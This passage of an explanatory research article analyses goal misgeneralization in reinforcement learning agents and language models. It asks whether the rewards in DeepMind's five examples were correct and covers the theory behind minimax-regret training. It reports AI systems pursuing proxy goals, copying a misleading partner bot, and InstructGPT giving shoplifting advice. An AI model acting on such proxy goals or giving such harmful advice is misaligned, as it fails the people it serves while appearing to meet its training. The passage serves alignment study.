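5. After the person chooses, the agent practises for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate's scores as its reward.

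| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Maximizes the average of the two candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Uses the candidate a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The person's choice supplies one bit of information, just as a choice between flights E and F does in the flight-booking example. The result therefore supports the view that the original scores lacked information, and suggests that very little was missing once the algorithm had narrowed the possibilities to two.

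The agent that averaged the candidates had no such help, but the game made its task easier because an agent can usually fetch the coin and still go right. Averaging would be less useful in a maze where the agent had to choose between a gem and a line.

The size of the improvement should be treated with caution. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The comparison also didn't include an agent that practised in the new levels with the right-hand end as its goal, so some of the gain may come from practice. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, and their figures are not directly comparable with these.

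### Which goal does an agent learn?

Brown and Young (2026) systematically studied which goals agents learn when the training scores fit several goals, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, for 108 training histories in total. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

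The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices in pairs they had held back. The scores correctly predicted the object chosen more often 89.73% of the time. They point out that the training objective doesn't require an agent to have orderly preferences among objects it never trained on.

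Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues reported for the yellow gem. Brown and Young connect the preference for shape with earlier evidence that networks of this type tend to classify by shape. Visibility may also matter. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, whereas an object in the yellow-line maze might cover a single pixel, which is too small to show a shape.

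To predict what an agent will prefer, Brown and Young built a small model of how training changes the value it places on each feature. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal g, the model gives another object x the value

value of x = (1/τ) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

Here τ is a fitted constant, 0.698, which reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. K measures similarity by adding up a fitted number for each pairing of a feature of x with a feature of g. A larger number for a pair means that training on one feature raises the value of the other more.

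For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted similarity is 8.882 for cross with cross, 4.516 for red with red, and −0.414 for red with cross, which counts twice. So K(g, g) = 8.882 + 4.516 − 0.828 = 12.57. K(x, g) is 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.10 for a red ring. Dividing these by 12.57 and multiplying by 1/τ gives 0.90 and 0.35. The model then predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red ring about 63% of the time, leaving aside episodes in which it reaches neither. The similarity numbers describe how this kind of network learns from these pictures. The reward affects the choice only by determining which object, combining the two features, the agent was trained on.

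Earlier training also affected the agents' final preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could change the final preferences substantially. Over the whole dataset, though, a version of the model that ignored order predicted choices almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

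The study used one network design and one learning algorithm, and each agent had a single random seed. The seed alone can reverse an agent's preferences, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than results for individual agents.

Brown and Young do not say which object an agent should choose in the new mazes, and they call their subject goal *generalisation*. But their experiment shows that the result of auditing a reward can depend on how much of the agent's training the audit covers. Suppose a designer takes an agent that somebody else trained on blue diamonds, trains it on red crosses with a correct reward, and then finds it chasing blue objects. The second stage never rewarded the unwanted behaviour, but the first stage did, because it rewarded reaching something blue that the second designer never wanted.

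## Was the reward really correct in DeepMind's five examples?

Langosco and colleagues used games in which a program scores every action. Shah and colleagues wanted to show that goal misgeneralization also occurs in other kinds of system, and one of their five main examples is a language model that receives no reward. They designed three of the examples themselves and found the other two in systems that other teams had trained for other purposes. This matters because those teams' aims may not match the goal that Shah's group attributes to their systems.

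Their definition is also stricter than the one Langosco and colleagues used. It requires the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task well. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability. The four questions about the coin, maze and key games still apply.

### Monster Gridworld

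The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the contact destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't outrun them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while any monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

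The researchers trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and they got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

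The reward was correct both on the training data and in the test, where a useless shield earned 0 and an apple would have earned 1. The reward matched the designers' goal of eating apples and avoiding monsters.

It is less clear whether training contained situations that distinguished the two goals. Shah and colleagues say that the information needed to tell them apart was present, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But a shield also saved it from losing points, so the agent was right to learn that shields were valuable. It could learn that shields aren't always valuable only in a grid without monsters, and monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps.

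Such grids probably occurred in training, but rarely. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million short episodes. If it cleared the monsters in one episode in a thousand, it met 120,000 grids in which shields were useless. However, if chasing shields made it miss one apple in each of those grids, it lost an average of only 0.001 points per episode. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines α as the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and describes the original games of Langosco and colleagues as having α = 0. Monster Gridworld probably had a small positive α. That would fit the result, because the agents ended up between the two goals, with fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields.

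The difference in episode length between training and test doesn't explain the failure, even if episode length counts as part of the specification. An algorithm that trains on 25-step episodes maximizes points over 25 steps, while the test counts points over 200. For this difference to have caused the failure, the shorter horizon would have to make shields look more valuable than they are. It makes them look less valuable, because a shield takes time to fetch and pays off by removing a monster that would otherwise keep attacking. Once the monsters are gone, a shield is worth nothing over either horizon.

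The short episodes caused the failure by determining which situations the agent met. So episode length, like the coin's position in CoinRun, is part of the specification only if the specification includes the training levels and not just the reward function.

### Tree Gridworld

This agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop sustainably. The agent learns in one continuing run, without episodes or resets, on 256 copies of the grid at once. There is no separate test, so Shah and colleagues count all its experience up to any given point as training data.

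At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had ten trees. Its reward rose as it learned to chop. But it kept chopping when only one to three trees were left, and most of the grids lost all their trees, which led to a long period of almost no reward. Eventually the agent learned to leave scarce trees alone, and the forests recovered. From then on it chopped mainly when seven or more trees were standing. The researchers show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern in the others.

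The rule for new trees explains why the collapse was so sudden. When n trees are standing, and n is less than ten, the probability that a new one appears on a given step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
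| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

Going from nine trees to three reduces growth by only 40%, but removing the last tree practically stops it, so an agent that had never seen an empty grid had little evidence that this would happen.

A low enough discount factor could in principle have made deforestation the best policy, because an agent that gives little weight to later rewards should cut down every tree at once. The paper on Tree Gridworld doesn't state the discount factor, but it says the agent used the same learning algorithm as the CoinRun agent, which used settings from *V-MPO* (2019), the paper that introduced the algorithm. For Atari video games, *V-MPO* used a discount factor of 0.997 for agents trained on a single game and 0.99 for agents trained on many.

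Suppose the tree agent used one of these values and only one tree is left. Chopping it earns 1 point and then almost nothing. The alternative is to leave it standing and chop only the new trees that grow. Allowing for walking, assume that this yields a tree every 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is

γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + γ⁶⁰ + … = 0.818 / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 4.5

With γ = 0.997 it is about 16. Chopping the last tree would be the better choice only if the discount were below about 0.966. So if the agent inherited either setting, sustainable chopping was already the better choice under its objective, and the agent had not yet learned this.

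Whether the tree-chopping agent's reward was correct depends on whether we judge it by single actions or by the return, the agent's total reward over time. The agent got a point for chopping the last tree, just as it did for every other. By Steven Byrnes's test, the reward looks faulty, since training rewarded unwanted behaviour. But that test treats each point as approval of a single action. The agent's objective is the return, and chopping the last tree loses all the points that would have followed, so on this reading the reward was correct. The agent later learned to chop sustainably from the same reward function, which supports this reading.

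Because the agent later recovered, the deforestation could also be seen as unfinished learning. At its first peak, the agent had practised mostly on grids full of trees and was extrapolating to nearly empty ones. Every learner goes through such a stage, so it may be too much to say that the agent had the goal "chop trees as fast as possible". On the other hand, the agent was competent, it consistently chopped trees when they were scarce, and its behaviour in a new situation was bad for the intended goal, which meets the definition of goal misgeneralization.

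The researchers also tried a version in which no tree could ever grow on an empty grid. The agent destroyed the forests there too, and they never came back. Up to the collapse, it had learned in much the same way as before, so it would be odd to say it had a wrong goal only in the second version. Calling the first failure "unfinished learning" reflects that its consequences were reversible.

### The linear expressions

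The third example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for the value of each before giving the answer.

The researchers then tested Gopher on new expressions with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. With one or three unknowns, it asked for the right number of values, so it had not just copied the pattern of two questions. With none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied. The researchers describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one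 question before answering.

Nobody scored Gopher's answers during this experiment, and its weights didn't change. Before we can ask whether the "reward" was correct, we have to decide which of several things to count as the reward.

The ten dialogues are the closest match to training data. In them the computer asks for what it needs and no more, so they show only wanted behaviour. Every expression in them has at least one unknown, so they fit both "ask for any unknown values" and "ask at least one question". If the dialogues count as training data, the example has the same structure as the coin game.

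But the prompt also began with a written description of a computer that could evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". The computer would ask for the values of any unknown variables and give the answer once it knew them all. A reader who followed this description would not ask what 6 is. If the description is part of the specification, the specification covered the test case correctly, and Gopher failed to follow it. The problem is then that Gopher gave more weight to the examples than to the instruction, not that the specification left the goal open.

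The third candidate is Gopher's original training objective, predicting the next piece of text. After ten dialogues in which the computer's first line is a question, an eleventh that starts with a question is a reasonable prediction, even if this particular question is silly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the objective of predicting internet text "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. By that standard, Gopher was never trained on the goal that the test's designers wanted, and the error lies in the objective.

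Of the five cases, the dialogues best show that learning from examples can go wrong even if every example is right. They are much weaker evidence about correct rewards, because the score that a reward function would have given to "What's 6?" depends on which reward function we imagine.

### Cultural Transmission

The fourth example comes from a different DeepMind project. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained agents to learn from others in a simulated 3D world. The agent should visit at least four coloured spheres in a particular circular order, which changes each episode and which the agent doesn't know. It always earns 1 point for the first sphere. After that, it earns 1 point for visiting the next sphere in the order and loses 1 for visiting a wrong one. Going round in the opposite direction is equally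 good.

The agent often has a partner bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The bot disappears at random times, so the agent must also remember the route. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has only a 1 in 12 chance of being right, so following the bot is an attractive strategy.

Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert goes A, C, E, B, D, every step after the first leads to a wrong sphere. An agent that follows it through ten spheres scores −8 points instead of 10. In the experiment, the agent did much worse than one that acted at random. It receives its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have noticed that something was wrong.

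The points were correct in both training and the test. The agent earned them only for its own visits to spheres, and it scored badly when it followed a misguided bot, as it should have. But other factors also influenced what the agent learned.

The network was also trained to predict where its partner bot was. This didn't reward staying near the bot, because an agent that ran in the opposite direction could predict the bot's position just as well, and the signal was switched off whenever the agent was alone. It made the network represent the bot, and without it the agents failed to solve even part of the task. The signal is therefore part of the system's inductive bias, and it made one proxy, following the bot, much easier to learn.

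The partner was also always reliable in training. It knew the right order, so following it and visiting the spheres in the right order called for the same behaviour whenever it was present. The agent had no chance to learn that it should stop following a partner when doing so loses points. Bhoopchand and colleagues call its behaviour in such cases unsurprising for this reason, and suggest training with a variety of partners, including ones that make mistakes or have different objectives. As in the coin game, the fault is in the training situations.

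The third influence is harder to see, because it was part of the procedure that chose the training worlds. The researchers measured how much an agent benefited from its partner:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the bot's score. A_full is the agent's score when the bot stays for the whole episode, A_solo when the bot never appears, and A_half when the bot leaves halfway. If the bot scores 20, and the agent scores 20 when the bot stays or leaves halfway but 0 alone, CT is 1. An agent that scores 20 in all three cases has a CT of 0, although it is better at the task.

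In an early experiment with a single small, flat world, the agent learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trying spheres and observing the results. Its score kept rising while its CT fell towards 0. In the main experiment, the training procedure made the worlds harder when CT was high and easier when it was low, which kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85. This agent could not solve the task without a bot. The procedure did not change the reward, but it kept selecting worlds in which the agent depended on the bot.

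This makes it harder to say what the designers intended. Shah and colleagues give the intended goal as navigating to rewarding points. Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to produce an agent that could copy others, and one of their tests of success was whether it went round the spheres in the same direction as the bot, which it did in all 1,000 trials. By that measure, an agent that copies a wrong route does well. But they also list following bad demonstrations as a safety limitation and call it "objective misgeneralisation", so they evidently did not want the agent to copy others regardless of the route.

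The agent may also not count as capable under the stricter definition. To do well next to an anti-expert, an agent has to discover the right order on its own, which this one could not do. It would count as capable only if a little more training would teach it to. The early experiment suggests that such agents can learn to explore, but in a much simpler world. Without a test of whether a little more training is enough, some of the failure may be due to a lack of capability.

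### InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues call their last case only a possible example. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They suggest that the model was trained mainly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" call for the same response. If so, training didn't distinguish between the two goals, as in the coin game. But training may also have rewarded answers like this one.

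In OpenAI's procedure, human labellers ranked four to nine answers to each question, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

A labeller who followed the training instructions might well have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues knew about this gap. They allowed the model to produce harmful answers on request, and they explain that a different priority would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. This counts in favour of calling the failure reward misspecification, because feedback that followed the labellers' instructions would have been wrong by the standard the researchers ultimately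 cared about.

It doesn't settle the matter, since labellers don't all apply an instruction in the same way. Their rankings agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for answers to harmful questions were noisy. Noise of this kind can still have a definite effect on the model. The difference between the scores of two answers represents the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would prefer the first. If 60% of labellers prefer the shoplifting advice to a refusal, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores the advice higher by

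log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If only 40% prefer it, the advice scores lower by the same amount. Training then pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, although a separate penalty discourages large changes from its earlier behaviour. A small majority of labellers can therefore have much the same effect as unanimous agreement, and the diagnosis depends on whether more than half of them preferred the advice.

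To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons, so the data cannot show how a group would have split on a given answer. The training data could also favour the advice by chance, even if most labellers would reject it. If 40% of labellers prefer the advice and five different people each judge one comparison like this, there is a 32% chance that at least three favour it. The reward model also learns from similar questions, which could correct the error or spread it to other cases.

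The published figures do not show how many such questions there were. Ouyang and colleagues report that 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content, but that category is much broader than requests for help with a crime. They chose the shoplifting question by hand to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the model answered this way.

It would help to know how labellers ranked answers of this kind, how the reward model scored the advice and a polite refusal, and how many harmful questions the language model received while it trained on those scores. The case would be goal misgeneralization if the rankings and scores consistently favoured refusals, and misspecification if they favoured the advice. If the model received no harmful questions during that training, the answer would again depend on how people would have scored a situation they never saw.

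### The five examples side by side

In the table, Gopher's sample dialogues count as its training data. "Correct reward" means that the reward was correct on both the training data and the test behaviour.

| Example | Scores given in training | Score of the test behaviour | Distinguishing situations in training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Correct | Useless shields earn 0, and apples would have earned 1 | Probably a few, very rare | Correct reward; episodes too short to show when shields stop being useful |
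| Tree Gridworld | Correct as part of a long-run total, though the last tree also earned a point | 1 point per tree, then almost nothing | Hardly any before the forests collapsed, many afterwards | Correct reward; a wrong goal that further learning removed |
| Linear expressions | None; ten correct dialogues instead | Undefined, though the written description rules the question out | None in the dialogues | Correct examples; no reward to assess |
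| Cultural Transmission | Correct | Strongly negative, as it should be | None with a misleading partner | Correct reward; the partner and the choice of worlds both favoured copying, and the agent may have lacked the skill to do otherwise |
| InstructGPT | Unknown, possibly mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided; the instructions to labellers point towards misspecification |

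## Can the wrong goal be learned when the reward is right on every possible state?

Most of the reward functions in the 2022 experiments were correct in the test as well as in training. Even if a reward function gives the wanted score in every possible situation, an agent can still learn a proxy goal from it when the situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal never occur in training, or are so rare that ignoring them barely lowers the agent's reward. The agent cannot learn a proxy goal if every situation has some chance of occurring in training, training finds the exact best policy, and the agent can tell the situations apart, but no real training run meets all three conditions.

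### Levels that separate two goals

Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out much of the mathematics in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The true goal R and the proxy goal R̃ are both defined on every level, and the policy observes which level it is in. V(π; θ) is the average return that policy π earns in level θ under the true goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. They sort the levels by what pursuing the proxy can cost there:

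- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the true goal by more than C.

One of their games is a maze in which a mouse should reach some cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same route is shortest for both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without touching the cheese, so the level usually distinguishes the goals.

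If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets no reward, so the level gives no evidence against the proxy, wherever the cheese is. If they cut it off from the corner instead, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including one that collects the cheese. That level still counts as distinguishing, because the definition requires only *some* of the proxy's best policies to do badly on the true reward.

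Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Distinguishing levels never occur in training

If α is 0, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns the highest possible average return in training, because the behaviour that is best for the proxy in each training level is also best for the true goal.

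A perfect optimizer with unlimited training data may therefore return the proxy policy. The reward function gives the right score for a coin on a ledge, but the training algorithm never uses that score. More computing power would not help, since no policy scores higher in training. In deployment, the proxy policy's return can fall short of the best possible return by more than β × C.

A lemma by Friedl and colleagues on ambiguous training environments gives a similar result in a different formalism. They represent an environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of random variables in which some nodes are decisions and one is the utility, the score that training maximizes. A change of situation replaces the probabilities of some variables. For example, moving an AI that answers questions about weather reports from a cool country to a hot one might raise the average temperature from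 10°C to 20°C. An agent has a policy for each resulting distribution, and it is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for each.

The result rests on three definitions:

- Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very poor by the standard of U.
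- An agent *goal misgeneralizes* if it is robustly capable under U in training, but in new distributions is robustly capable under Ũ and very poor under U.

Suppose an agent pursues Ũ optimally in every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, its training policies are also optimal for U, so it performs perfectly in training. Because Ũ diverges from U, the agent does very badly under U in some distribution, which cannot be a training distribution because the agent does well in all of those. So a training method that may return any agent that is perfect in training may return one that misgeneralizes.

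Nothing in the proof requires U to be wrong anywhere, and U gives the agent's failure the low score it deserves.

The most important assumption is that the method *may* return any robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A strategy would not be indifferent if its developers knew that their network's inductive bias favoured the intended goal, or if they could examine an agent's internal workings and reject the wrong one. The paper limits its impossibility claim to strategies that depend only on behaviour.

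The ambiguity condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the true goal is to reach the coin, and the proxy is to reach the coin and jump at least once on the way. If jumping doesn't reduce the true reward, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. But many policies that are optimal for the true goal never jump, so the training is not ambiguous by the definition. A method that accepts any policy optimal for the true goal could still return one that jumps. The proof needs only that every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a non-distinguishing level.

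Friedl and colleagues consider feedback that is wrong in training, from an evaluator whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. They prove that every robustly capable agent then gives the evaluator's mistaken answers, because those answers score highest. The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision that affects only its own score, provided the best decision depends on the situation. Predictably wrong feedback therefore makes the failure certain for a capable agent, while correct but ambiguous feedback only makes it possible.

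### Distinguishing levels are rare

Distinguishing levels do occur in most realistic training, if only occasionally. A perfect optimizer would then notice that the proxy policy earns slightly less than the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model imperfect training by supposing that it returns some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns the standard objective, the highest average return on a fixed training distribution. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

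- earns within ε of the best possible return in training,
- pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, and
- falls short of the best deployment return by more than β × C.

In each distinguishing level, the proof has this policy follow the proxy behaviour that does badly under the true goal. In the other levels, the policy does as well as any other. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and at most α on average in training. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

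Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, it loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

Actual returns show where a policy can fall within these limits. Say the best policy earns 0.8 in every level, and the proxy policy earns 0.8 in ordinary levels but 0.2 in distinguishing ones:

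| | Distinguishing levels | Best policy | Proxy policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | 0.8 | 0.794 | 0.006 |
| Deployment | 90% | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

An α no larger than ε is sufficient for this failure but not necessary. In the example, where α is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.007 would still allow the proxy policy. Even a tolerance of 0.003 would allow a policy that pursues the proxy in half of the distinguishing levels and the true goal in the other half. That policy would lose 0.27 in deployment.

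The theorem shows that such policies are acceptable to an approximate optimizer, but not that training will find one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did not model inductive bias. The way networks learn gives some reason for concern. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents that already valued one feature of an object learned less about a second feature. Brown and Young compare this with *gradient starvation*, in which features that a network already relies on suppress the learning of others. A mouse that has learned to reach the corner collects nearly all the reward available, so training has little left to correct.

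### When the failure is impossible

Goal misgeneralization cannot occur if the reward is right everywhere and three other conditions hold: training includes every level that deployment could present, each with a probability above zero; training finds a policy with exactly the highest average return; and the policy can observe which level it is in.

Write Λ(θ) for the probability of level θ in training. The argument runs as follows.

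1. For each level θ there is a policy π*_θ that earns the highest possible return in that level.
2. Since a policy can observe the level, one policy π* can follow π*_θ whenever it is in level θ. It earns the highest possible return in all the levels at once.
3. Suppose training returns a policy π that falls short of the best return in some level θ₀ by an amount d greater than 0.
4. The difference between the two policies' training averages is

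   V(π*; Λ) − V(π; Λ) = Σ_θ Λ(θ) [V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ)] ≥ Λ(θ₀) × d > 0

No term in the sum is negative, because no policy beats π* in any level. The term for θ₀ is positive, because Λ(θ₀) is. So π* has a higher training average than π, which means π is not the best policy. This contradicts the assumption that training is exact.

A policy that training returns must therefore be best in every level, and it stays best however the proportions of levels change in deployment. The rest of the argument depends on the second step, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in an appendix. John Wentworth argued in 2020 that a complete search leaves no room for a wrong goal, and in this setting his argument holds without any dispute about what belongs in the specification.

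The same sum shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when training is slightly inexact. Let K be the largest factor by which any level becomes more common in deployment. Then

loss in deployment ≤ K × loss in training

In the example above, distinguishing levels go from 1% of levels in training to 90% in deployment, so K is 90 if the mixture within each kind of level stays the same. The proxy policy's training loss of 0.006 becomes a deployment loss of exactly 90 × 0.006 = 0.54. To keep the deployment loss below 0.05, the designers would have to bring the training loss below about 0.0006. As α approaches 0, K grows without limit, and if distinguishing levels never occur in training, the inequality puts no limit on the deployment loss.

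A level can also have a positive probability of being sampled without the agent ever meeting it. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues have 13 by 13 squares, and a random generator decides whether to place a wall on each square, which allows more than 10⁵⁰ layouts. Their agents trained for 200 to 400 million steps, so they met only a tiny fraction of these. Such training can only estimate the average over all levels, and the agent must generalize to the levels it never sampled. The proof is about the objective that training aims at, and a real run can miss that objective on those levels.

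The policy must also be able to tell levels apart. An agent that must choose the wall or the ledge before it sees the coin will pick whichever was more common in training, and no reward function can prevent that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the resulting loss *irreducible regret*, because no single policy is best in both kinds of level. They model it by allowing only policies that act alike in situations the agent cannot distinguish. A network too small to represent the combined policy π* would face the same kind of restriction.

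### Minimax expected regret

Exact optimization is out of reach, but designers can change what training optimizes. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the return the policy earns:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A policy that pursues a proxy has no regret in non-distinguishing levels and more than C in a distinguishing level where it takes the bad route. *Minimax expected regret* is the objective of making the worst case as small as possible:

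min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ to maximize the policy's regret, and the policy is trained to minimize it. In the corridor, the adversary would move the coin away from the wall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best in deployment. This holds for any deployment distribution over the levels in the model. The combined policy π* has zero regret in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one in deployment. With a tolerance of 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02, whereas the standard objective permitted a loss above 0.45.

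The share α does not appear in this theorem, because the adversary decides how often each level occurs. Under the standard objective, a rare level has little weight even if the policy fails there completely. If the adversary comes only within δ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

Minimax expected regret is also a necessary objective in one sense. Any policy that comes within ε of the best return on *every* possible distribution is, by definition, within ε of the best by minimax expected regret, even if designers find it by some other training method.

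When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels that gave the lowest return, the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. The adversary filled its collection with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Such mazes made up about 80% of the collection for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the agent learned nothing from them. The best possible return is also zero, which means there is no regret, so a regret-based method discards them.

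This guarantee depends on the reward reliably distinguishing levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. Alice's written reward breaks that assumption because it gave lava a score of 0, so on the deployment map the route across the lava totalled 13 and the safe route 2. A robot that took the safe route would have a regret of 11 by the written reward. An adversary seeking high regret would keep sending the robot to maps with lava until the robot learned to drive across. Under ordinary training on maps without lava, the mistake in the reward would not have affected what the robot learned. Minimax regret is therefore a remedy when the reward is right everywhere, but it can make a reward that is wrong in rare situations considerably more harmful.

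### What the grid-world experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in simplified versions of three of the games from Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. They also measured how well each agent did in ordinary levels and on the proxy goal, to confirm that a low score on distinguishing levels meant a wrong goal.

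The standard method drew levels at random from the training distribution. Against it they ran two methods that approximate the adversary:

- *Prioritized level replay* keeps a collection of 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is highest, and trains the agent only on those. It finds new candidates by sampling from the training distribution.
- *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained on, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the alterations never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

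Both methods need an estimate of regret. One estimate subtracted the agent's current return in a level from the highest return it had achieved there. The other used the true maximum return, which the researchers computed by solving each maze. Designers would not have the true maximum in practice. Even in these small mazes, computing it for the keys and chests meant checking 21,600 sequences of pick-ups for each level.

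| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% | Every variant succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% | Succeeded with the true maximum; ACCEL did worse than random sampling with the estimated one |

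Randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels was enough to improve *CoinRun* agents markedly. In the corner game and the keys-and-chests game, random sampling needed a larger share of distinguishing levels. In the dish game, the share depended on what the agent saw. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When they encoded both once, even random sampling was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. The reward and the levels were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from inductive bias.

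Longer training helped a little, as expected if it reduces the tolerance ε. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of levels in the dish game, random sampling gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When they made up a smaller share, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still reduced the wrong goal less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true maximum, was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, the standard versions of both methods failed because neither could create one. When the researchers let ACCEL's alterations move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented the failure even then. The researchers were still supplying the missing levels, but through the alterations they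 allowed.

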